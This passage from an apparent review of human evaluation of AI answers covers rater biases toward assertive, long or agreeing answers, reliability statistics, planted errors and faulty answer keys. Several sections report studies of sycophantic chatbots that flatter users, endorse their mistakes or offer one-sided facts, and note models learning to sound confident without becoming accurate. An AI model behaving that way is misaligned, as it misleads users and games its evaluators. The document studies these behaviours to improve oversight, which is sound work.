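The pairs were not cleanly controlled, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so there were fewer errors to miss. But that can't explain the whole result, because the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers admit that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, and a replication with outside fact-checkers would be more convincing.

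Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written for a different question, and crowdworkers rated these lower than the proper answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the question. Separate scores for accuracy and relevance may therefore partly reflect one overall impression, as ratings of the teacher's accent did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

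Assertiveness also correlated strongly (0.68) with overall quality scores, but that is weaker evidence, since good answers may sound more assertive. The models in this experiment are several generations old, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* still cited the experiment in 2026 as the evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Newer models probably make fewer and subtler errors, which might lead evaluators to rely more on tone, but that is a guess.

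### Length, formatting and position

The usual evidence on length is indirect. According to the same 2026 paper's summary of earlier work, models trained or prompted to mimic human judgements favour longer answers. They may have learned this preference from people, or they may exaggerate a mild human one. Ordinary comparisons can't show how much people value length itself, because longer answers often contain more information.

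Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of content by comparing three versions of an answer. For example, one answer about ibuprofen could have 80 words, a second could reach 160 by repeating itself, and a third could reach 160 by adding a warning about kidney disease. If evaluators prefer the repetitive answer to the short one, length itself is swaying them. Their choices between the two 160-word answers show whether they also respond to content.

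Formatting is easier to isolate because a developer can present the same words as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. But there is little good evidence on how much formatting sways human evaluators, and preferring the list could be reasonable if it is easier to follow.

Developers can measure the effect of position from ordinary comparisons if the order of the answers is random. If position has no effect, the answer on the left should win about half the time. If it wins 540 of 1,000 comparisons, its win rate is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 57%. Random order keeps this bias from favouring either model, but the bias still adds noise. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, position strongly affected which of several identical stockings people chose. The effect on raters probably depends on the screen layout and on how close the answers are in quality, so developers should measure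 it on their own platforms.

### Source labels

A developer can test whether a label sways evaluators by attaching different labels to the same text. Half the evaluators might read a paragraph labeled "written by a doctor", while the other half read it labeled "written by an AI".

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses this design with AI models as the judges. The researchers matched the items for quality and gave them true or false authorship labels. Judges gave their own items an average score of 5.16 when the items were labeled as their own and 4.60 when they were labeled as another model's. Since the items were the same, the label accounts for the 0.56-point difference. In a separate experiment without labels, the judges showed no significant preference for their own selections once the researchers controlled for quality and for how severe each judge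 was.

The design can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the actual source. This is its main advantage over checking whether evaluators rate AI work lower, since they might do so because the work is worse.

AI judges may not react to labels as people do. The closest human evidence is the experiment in which participants saw more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. The algorithm label told participants both that the decisions weren't theirs and that a machine had made them. Since participants judged other people's decisions much as they judged the algorithm's, the machine label may have mattered less than whether the decisions were their own.

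### Agreement with the evaluator's politics

A true controlled pair is impossible here, because an argument for rent control and an argument against it can't make the same claims. The developer can get around this by recording the evaluators' own views and showing the same two answers to people on both sides.

In an invented example, 70% of left-wing evaluators and 40% of right-wing evaluators choose the left-wing answer, which is 0.85 and −0.41 in log-odds. Better writing in the left-wing answer should raise both numbers by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels its effect. Half the difference, 0.63, is the effect of agreeing with an answer's politics. The average, 0.22, is the advantage of the left-wing answer itself. This assumes that both sides respond equally to good writing and are equally partisan.

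The evidence on political agreement comes mainly from conversations. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, for example, people thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to measuring evaluators' blindness directly, but it does not show how often raters would choose the worse of two answers because it agreed with their politics.

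### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

When people chat with a sycophantic model and then rate it, they are rating a model that has flattered them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that either took that person's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

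Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion about trust and preference.

In the live experiment, though, the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The result therefore shows only that people preferred an AI that took their side to one that took the opposite side, not that they would prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

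Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions of the same model, one told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. A simulated user then repeatedly pushed them for wrong answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated that version.

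| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default on trust |
| Default | 59.6% | No significant difference from either sycophantic version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the default |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default |

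The ratings did not differ detectably between a chatbot that usually stuck to the truth and one that nearly always gave in. However, the raters had discussed opinions and never saw the factual test, so they had little chance to notice the difference. With only about 50 raters per version, the study could also easily have missed a gap of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

The accurate version may have done badly because people dislike disagreement or because it was a bit cold. Its instructions changed both its willingness to disagree and its tone, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two. Its average rating for respect was 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

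More sycophancy can even lower the ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot and some to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was leaning towards.

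These results are compatible. People seem to prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that opposes them, but they don't keep rewarding more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. A developer who compares only "sycophantic" with "very sycophantic" answers could therefore conclude that its raters have no bias toward sycophancy, even though both versions already benefit from that bias.

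### Whether people notice sycophancy

People can be swayed by flattery they recognise, so whether they notice it is a separate question. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs that participants had noticed in their short written reflections on the AI. They used a language model to find the reflections that called the AI objective, fair or unbiased. These made up 7% of reflections on the sycophantic AI and 8% of those on the other AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

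The participants' reflections are weak evidence. They show only that people volunteered praise for objectivity about equally often for each kind of AI. Each participant saw only one kind, nobody asked them about objectivity, and over 90% didn't mention it. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. Retellings tend to be bolder. For example, the security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that participants "couldn't tell the difference".

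In another experiment, described in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot tended to endorse the student's mistaken ideas, and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

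In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five mentioned differences other than sycophancy, such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and seven described sycophancy in some form. The paper's headline figure of 71% who failed to notice the sycophancy combines the first two groups. Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student's questions weren't open-ended enough.

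Students also gave the chatbots statistically similar scores for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they thought the correcting chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. They noticed part of the effect but mostly didn't attribute it to the chatbot's agreeableness. With only 24 students, the study could have missed smaller differences in the ratings.

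The interviews also showed a pattern much like the bias blind spot. When asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 students described them as too ready to agree, but eight of them had not identified sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used. However, the sessions were short and the two programs had different faults, which would have made the chatbots harder to compare.

Outside readers do much better. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read other people's conversations with a chatbot, then said whether they agreed with statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". In two samples of nearly 300 people each, readers gave clearly higher sycophancy scores to chatbots instructed to be sycophantic.

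| Study | Who judged | How researchers asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | People whose side the AI took or opposed | Open reflection | 7% and 8% called the AI objective |
| Bo and colleagues | Students who used both chatbots | Interview about differences | 7 of 24 described sycophancy |
| Rehani and colleagues | Readers of other people's chats | Direct questions about flattery and agreement | Clearly higher scores for sycophantic chatbots |

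Rehani's readers were judging flattery aimed at somebody else, but they also had direct questions to answer, and the questions may have helped them notice the flattery more than being outsiders did. An experiment could separate the two effects by putting the same questions to the users and to outside readers of the same conversations.

Some users detect sycophancy without help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had spotted stock praise, such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others had compared the answer with another chatbot's, proposed ideas they knew to be bad, or pretended to be a different person. Because people who write about sycophancy online have already noticed it, the study can't show how common such detection is. But several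 of their methods amount to informal controlled tests, in which the user changes one thing and sees how the chatbot responds. A rater who sees each answer only once can't make that comparison.

### Sycophancy without false statements

A chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which facts to mention, even if it says nothing false and doesn't flatter them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to supply evidence confirming the user's guess. Of the people who instead received random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among users of the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's examples could all be correct and still leave the user stuck, because they never contradicted the guess.

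Similarly, in the experiments with political chatbots, one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for evaluators, the flattery they can most easily spot changes their minds less than one-sided facts do. A reviewer who checks every sentence of a one-sided safety report might find no errors and approve it.

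### When a feature deserves to count

An evaluator who prefers long answers might be right to prefer them, since a longer answer may include a warning that the short one leaves out. Style can be informative too. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in answers that used more complex language. Preferring answers that agree with the user can also be reasonable, because users are often right. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it improved people's accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, and on average it drew their decisions away from their initial leanings.

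Controlled pairs answer part of this objection. If both versions make the same claims, a preference for the assertive one can't reflect better information. But the evaluator may be following a rule of thumb that works on ordinary answers, where confident writers are more often right. Controlled pairs remove the connection between confidence and accuracy that makes this rule useful.

The developer can check how useful the rule is by having experts identify the more accurate answer in a sample of ordinary pairs. Suppose the more assertive answer is the more accurate one in 55% of pairs. Evaluators who judged accuracy perfectly would then choose the assertive answer 55% of the time, and a reward model based only on tone would learn to score it ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, points higher. In the invented example above, tone added 0.62 points, about three times as much. Training could also weaken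 the link between assertiveness and accuracy, because a model can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate.

When people want comfort or company, there may be no correct answer to compare a chatbot's response with. Rehani and colleagues found that chatbots readers rated as more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. Readers thought well of chatbots that seemed enthusiastic but badly of those that seemed obsequious. Noshin and colleagues describe isolated or traumatised users who sought affirmation. A developer who trained away every sign of warmth would remove something these users value.

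Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on what the developer asked for. When evaluators are told to choose the more accurate answer, favoring an assertive tone is an error, and researchers can measure it with pairs of answers that differ only in tone. But an evaluator told only to choose the better answer can favor a confident tone or a longer explanation and still be following the instructions.

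## Measuring reliability with repeats, disagreement and planted errors

A controlled pair tests one feature that somebody already suspects of causing bias. Developers can also look for problems they haven't identified in advance by giving the same person the same item twice, comparing different people's verdicts on one item, or comparing verdicts with an outside standard, such as an error they planted.

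Repeated ratings of the same output show how inconsistent a rater is, and comparing raters shows how much they differ. Neither method reveals a shared bias, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer agrees with herself and with colleagues who share that preference. Only an outside standard can reveal such a bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, distinguishes reliability from validity because scores can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

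### Giving the same person the same item twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

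A 68% rate means participants behaved roughly as if each judgement had a one-in-five chance of going against their own leaning. A rater who picks the answer she leans towards with probability p each time will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. This estimate is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a mismatch. With ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points above or below 68%.

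People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), participants rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first, though that is a generous margin on such a short scale. The same participants agreed only modestly with each other about whether two answers had similar meanings, so much of their disagreement probably came from stable differences in what they counted as similar.

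A consistent rater may still have misunderstood the task. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training models with human feedback, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the developer meant something else.

Inconsistent raters may skew results as well as add noise. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping any group of raters would change some verdicts, because smaller panels are noisier, so a developer who tries this should compare the result with that of dropping the same number of raters at random.

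Reviewers can also find missed errors by checking the same work a second time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators rechecked translations in which they had already marked the errors. They left over 80% of their marks unchanged, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. If reviewers of AI work are similar, someone who reads a long safety report only once will miss many errors they could have found on a second reading.

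### Measuring agreement between people

Raw agreement makes raters look better than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. In an invented example, two reviewers judge the same 100 answers and each accepts 80. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they split on the other 20, so they agree on 80%. But if each had accepted 80% of the answers at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

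κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger panels in which not everyone rates everything.

Kappa can also mislead. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that a language model had assigned. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. Two people who each mark 96% of items as correct will agree on about 92% by chance, so agreement of 92.6% is barely above chance and gives a kappa near zero. Another version of the statistic, which assumes chance agreement of 50%,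 gave 0.853 for the same verdicts. A developer should report the raw agreement and the share of each verdict alongside kappa, and should also check how often raters agree on the rare verdict, especially when it identifies dangerous answers.

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers judged whether texts were factually consistent. Of the texts they unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the researchers' corrected ones. The researchers blame inattention, which fits the workers' near-random overall agreement. But inattention can act like a shared bias, because people who skim a text all tend to report finding nothing wrong.

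### What a larger panel can fix

Suppose n people each score an item once, and the developer averages their scores. Each score differs from the correct one for three reasons: a shared bias that is the same for everyone, the rater's personal leaning, and her inconsistency from one occasion to the next. Averaging leaves the shared bias untouched and divides the variance from the other two by n:

expected squared error = shared bias² + (variance between raters + variance within raters) / n

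In an invented example, the shared bias is 0.5 and the two variances add up to 1.

| Raters | Shared bias² | Variance / n | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Going from one rater to five removes most of the error. Using 25 raters instead of five costs five times as much but removes far less, and the error never falls below 0.25 however many raters are used. The formula assumes that raters judge independently. If they confer, their errors become correlated and averaging helps less.

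Asking one person several times is a poor substitute for asking several people. If raters share a bias of 0.5, and the variance is 0.6 between raters and 0.4 within them, five scores from one person have an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.93, compared with 0.45 for one score from each of five people. The developer cannot estimate the shared bias from the spread of the scores, because the spread is the same whether that bias is 0 or 5.

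Majority voting can make things worse. Suppose each rater independently picks the wrong answer with probability 0.6, perhaps because it sounds more authoritative. The majority of five is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 25 raters, the majority is wrong 85% of the time.

A developer could easily miss this because such items may be a small share of the total. Suppose raters are wrong 60% of the time on a tenth of the items and 20% of the time on the rest. A single rater is then wrong on 24% of all items, a majority of five on 12%, and a majority of 25 on about 8.5%. The overall error rate falls as the panel grows, but nearly all of the largest panel's errors are on the difficult tenth, where it does worse than a single rater would.

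On the difficult items, 25 raters split about 15 to 10, while on the others they split about 20 to 5. The developer can therefore use close votes to decide which items to send to an expert, although she can't use them to determine which side is right. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the vote won't be close, and she can't identify the item this way.

### Harsh and lenient raters

Raters often differ in severity, or how low they tend to score work of the same quality. If a harsh rater scores one chatbot and a lenient rater scores another, the second may look better when it isn't. Severity matters less when one rater compares two answers, since she is equally harsh on both.

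*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) examined 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained raters. At least three raters were consistently lenient and three consistently harsh. One of the harsh raters also tended to score near the middle of the seven-point scale, which hides differences between good and bad summaries.

Adjusting statistically for these habits changed the ranking of the summarization systems. Two models trained on human feedback rose above every other model and the human-written summaries. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers couldn't estimate a joint model and had to fit each system separately, and because some severity estimates came from few ratings. They call the work a proof of concept.

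This analysis measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so if all 15 had been too generous, none would have stood out. That could have happened here, because most of them gave a great many sevens, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say the sevens might reflect good summaries or raters who couldn't tell the levels apart.

### How many raters each item needs

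With money for 1,000 ratings, a developer could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or 20 people rate each of 50. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find out which approach is better. From real datasets, such as social media comments rated for toxicity, they simulated two models, one that answered just like the human raters and one that was somewhat worse. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show which model was better.

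The best design depended on how the models were scored. When a model only had to match the majority's verdict, the best design for the toxicity data used 2,500 ratings, with one per comment. When it had to match the whole spread of opinion, 1,000 ratings were enough, but the best design had 120 people rating each comment. That covers only about eight comments, which could hardly represent all the ways a comment can be toxic. The result is therefore better read as a reason to add raters than as a design to copy.

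In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this work for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to capture a range of opinion, and that developers often need more than ten. For matching the majority's verdict, they recommend adding more items instead.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers was more pessimistic about small panels. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared designs with the same total number of ratings and found steadier rankings when one person rated each item than when two people rated half as many items. These results seem compatible, since ranking systems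 by their average quality is a different goal from describing how opinions vary.

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated every rating as independent, but a harsh rater is harsh on every item she sees. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by keeping batches of toxicity comments together with the people who rated them. The number of ratings needed to compare two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Developers who ignore which rater gave each rating will therefore tend to be overconfident in their results.

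These studies test whether a new set of ratings would support the same conclusion. They treat the raters' own responses as the truth, so any bias the raters share counts as correct. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the budget on covering many items and have a larger panel rate a random subset, which shows how much people differ without paying for that panel for every item.

### Why raters disagree

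Disagreement is common in the data that developers use to train reward models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted the pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

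The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's preferences rather than rating errors. If so, treating the minority's votes as noise discards information about what users want.

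The classification doesn't quite establish this. Reading a pair can show that one answer is longer, but showing that length caused the disagreement would take a controlled pair. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Even a sincere preference for longer answers is an error if the instructions ask for the more accurate answer.

Raters' backgrounds also affect their verdicts. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels with different members judging AI-generated images. Women flagged more images as harmful than men did for every type of harm, and they flagged most of the images that men flagged. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased between 24 and 28 images that other groups had marked safe. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that religious leaning, age and sexuality were the traits most strongly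 linked to people's scores in the dataset of toxic comments.

Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in knowledge rather than values. A South Asian rater may recognise an insulting stereotype that other raters have never come across. If they would agree with her once she explained it, they had missed a fault, and a developer who filed the case under "different perspectives" would overlook their error.

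### Telling mistakes from differences in values

If disagreement is error, the developer should correct it or average it away. If raters want different things, averaging may produce a verdict that suits nobody, so the developer has to decide whose preference counts or let the model behave differently for different users. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the developer should first check whether the raters have a preference at all. They cite a classic finding from political surveys that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same question months apart.

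Their paper proposes repeating items, rewording questions and checking how people interpret the criteria. The table combines these tests with a factual check.

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No settled opinion | Repeat the item after a delay | The rater's own verdict keeps changing |
| Unclear instructions | Define the criterion and ask again | Disagreement shrinks |
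| A mistake or missed fact | Ask for the specific fault and have an expert check it | The check settles the matter |
| Different values | Apply all the other tests | People accept the same facts but keep their verdicts |

Suppose raters are comparing two chatbot replies to someone grieving for a parent. Half prefer a list of practical steps and half prefer a few kind sentences. If the split disappears once the developer explains that "better" means more useful for arranging the funeral, unclear instructions caused it. If both sides already understand what she means by "better", agree that the steps are accurate, and still prefer the same replies a month later, the split probably reflects a real difference in what people want.

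The tests can give mixed results. An evaluator torn between two real considerations may change her verdict from one week to the next, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that these verdicts can still carry a weak signal. Such verdicts should count for less than a firm preference but more than a random click.

### When one person settles disputes

Many teams send disagreements to a senior rater, and naive realism makes this risky. When two raters agree with her and one doesn't, she is likely to blame the dissenter and may never consider that she and the other two share a bias.

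Suppose a chatbot describes arranged marriage as if it were always forced. Two raters find the answer fair, one objects, and the senior rater sides with the two. The company records the objection as an error. After a few months of similar cases, the dissenter has the team's highest error rate and the company stops giving her work. The quality report then shows higher agreement as an improvement. This example is invented, and its psychology comes from studies of other kinds of dispute. But developers do remove disagreement from their data. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out samples on which raters disagreed strongly, so Zhang and colleagues had to go back to the original ratings.

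Some evidence suggests that lone dissenters are worth listening to. When the experts in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* discussed their disagreements, 69.3% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a fault that the other had missed. This makes sense because a person who has found a fault can show it to others, who may not have looked in the right place.

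The senior rater should therefore have to write down a checkable fact that shows one side is wrong. If she can't, she should record the dispute as unresolved and keep all the verdicts.

### Planted errors

To find out what a whole panel misses, a developer can plant errors in otherwise sound work and count how many the evaluators catch. She might change a drug dose, reverse a comparison or delete a step that an argument depends on. Because she made the change, she knows the correct verdict without asking the panel.

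Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 63% to 90%, so they might be missing one error in ten or more than one in three. Thirty planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but too few to rank two competent reviewers. Narrowing the margin to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 250.

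The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer found 40 real errors and catches 80% of errors, there were about 50 to begin with and about ten remain. Given the interval around the catch rate, the original total could be anywhere from 44 to 64. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic because an AI system's real mistakes may be plausible in ways that a developer's quick alterations are not.

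The test also needs some error-free work, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Riley and colleagues tested whether professional translators would accept false error marks. They gave the translators a document whose errors appeared to be marked already, and added false marks to randomly chosen words that three earlier raters had all left unmarked. The translators could delete or change any mark. On average, they left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German.

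Individual translators varied widely around these averages. The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks in one language pair and 13.5% in the other, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%. A few of the "false" marks may have landed on real problems that earlier raters missed, but this can't plausibly explain a figure that high. The experiment used only one document per language pair, so it is weak evidence of how common such translators are.

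Easier checks detect only inattention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included some pairs of identical answers, which anyone reading carefully should rate as the same. A rater can pass this kind of test and still believe false claims because they are stated confidently. To test for that bias, the developer could plant the same error in a confident answer and a cautious one, then compare how often raters catch it in each.

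Planted errors reveal a shared bias only if the person planting them doesn't share it. A team that never thinks about missing evidence won't plant an error by deleting some, so its reviewers will score well on a test that leaves out their main weakness. Errors taken from past failures or planted by people outside the team would make a better test.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers often compare evaluators with an expert's answer key instead of planting errors. But experts make mistakes too, and capable models now expose them. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with their own solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts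 corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case.

Faulty answer keys have distorted other results. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six sets of test problems. In three sets drawn from public sources, they examined 152 cases that graders had marked wrong. Only four were errors by the model, and the other 148 came from faulty questions, keys or grading. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote for the exam, correction raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47% to 79%, though the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions.

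A faulty answer key is especially harmful when the purpose is to find shared bias. If the key is wrong on 5% of items, an evaluator who makes no mistakes scores 95%, while one whose only mistakes are the key author's scores 100%, so the developer would prefer the second evaluator.

Both groups of physicists concentrated on cases where the model and the key disagreed. Ansari and colleagues, for instance, limited four of their six audits to questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong. This efficiently finds errors that made the model look worse than it was, but misses cases where the model and the key made the same mistake. A developer who checks a key should therefore also have someone solve a random sample of the items on which everyone agrees, without seeing the agreed answer.

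## Selecting, training and warning evaluators

Planted errors and controlled pairs reveal evaluators' mistakes only after they happen. A developer might try to prevent them by hiring people who know their own limits, training current evaluators, or warning them what to watch for. Researchers have tried versions of all three with students, online workers, risk analysts and people using algorithms, but apparently not with people who rate AI answers.

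### Measuring one person's blind spot

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures how large a person's blind spot is. Each of its 14 items describes a bias, such as doing something only because many others do it, or thinking too well of attractive people. Respondents rate how strongly they and the average American each show the bias, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). For each item, the self-rating is subtracted from the rating of the average American, and the score is the average of the 14 differences. Scores can range from −6 to 6, and a positive score means that the respondent claims to be less biased than average.

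Among 661 online workers in the United States, the average score was 1.48 (standard deviation 0.95). About 85% had a blind spot by a fairly loose statistical test, and only one person clearly showed the opposite pattern. When 83 people retook the questionnaire eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80, so the scale measures something reasonably stable.

Blind-spot scores don't seem to measure how well people make decisions. A hundred of the workers also took six tests of decision-making skills, such as ignoring money already spent and giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Their blind-spot scores had no detectable link with any of the six (the average correlation was 0.08), though a sample of 100 could easily miss a weak link. In another sample of 101, people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong (a correlation of about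 −0.2).

### Taking advice

People who think others are more biased than they are might also ignore what others tell them. To test this, Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each guess, participants saw what they took to be another participant's guess, and could change their own. The researchers measured how far they moved:

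weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People one standard deviation above the average blind-spot score gave advice a weight of 0.164, compared with 0.223 for those one standard deviation below.

Suppose someone first guesses 10 kg and is then advised that the answer is 20 kg. With a small blind spot she would move to about 12.2 kg, and with a large one to about 11.6 kg. If other people's guesses are as accurate as hers and their errors are independent, she should move halfway, to 15 kg. Almost everyone therefore uses advice too little, and a large blind spot makes this only slightly worse.

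If raters treat each other's verdicts in the same way, a rater who sees a colleague's score and is invited to reconsider will ignore most of the information in it. The developer would do better to collect both scores separately and average them.

### Who benefits from a lesson

In the last experiment, 297 people read a short article. Some read about the fundamental attribution error, the habit of attributing behaviour to someone's character when the situation explains it. One example was assuming that a nervous first-time bungee jumper is an anxious person. The others read an article of the same length about trust. Everyone then answered nine questions that tested for the error.

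The lesson reduced errors, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for people who scored below 2.55 on the blind-spot scale. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to correction. The coefficients in their regression suggest a different reading. They imply roughly these numbers of errors out of nine:

| Blind-spot score | After the unrelated article | After the lesson |
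| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

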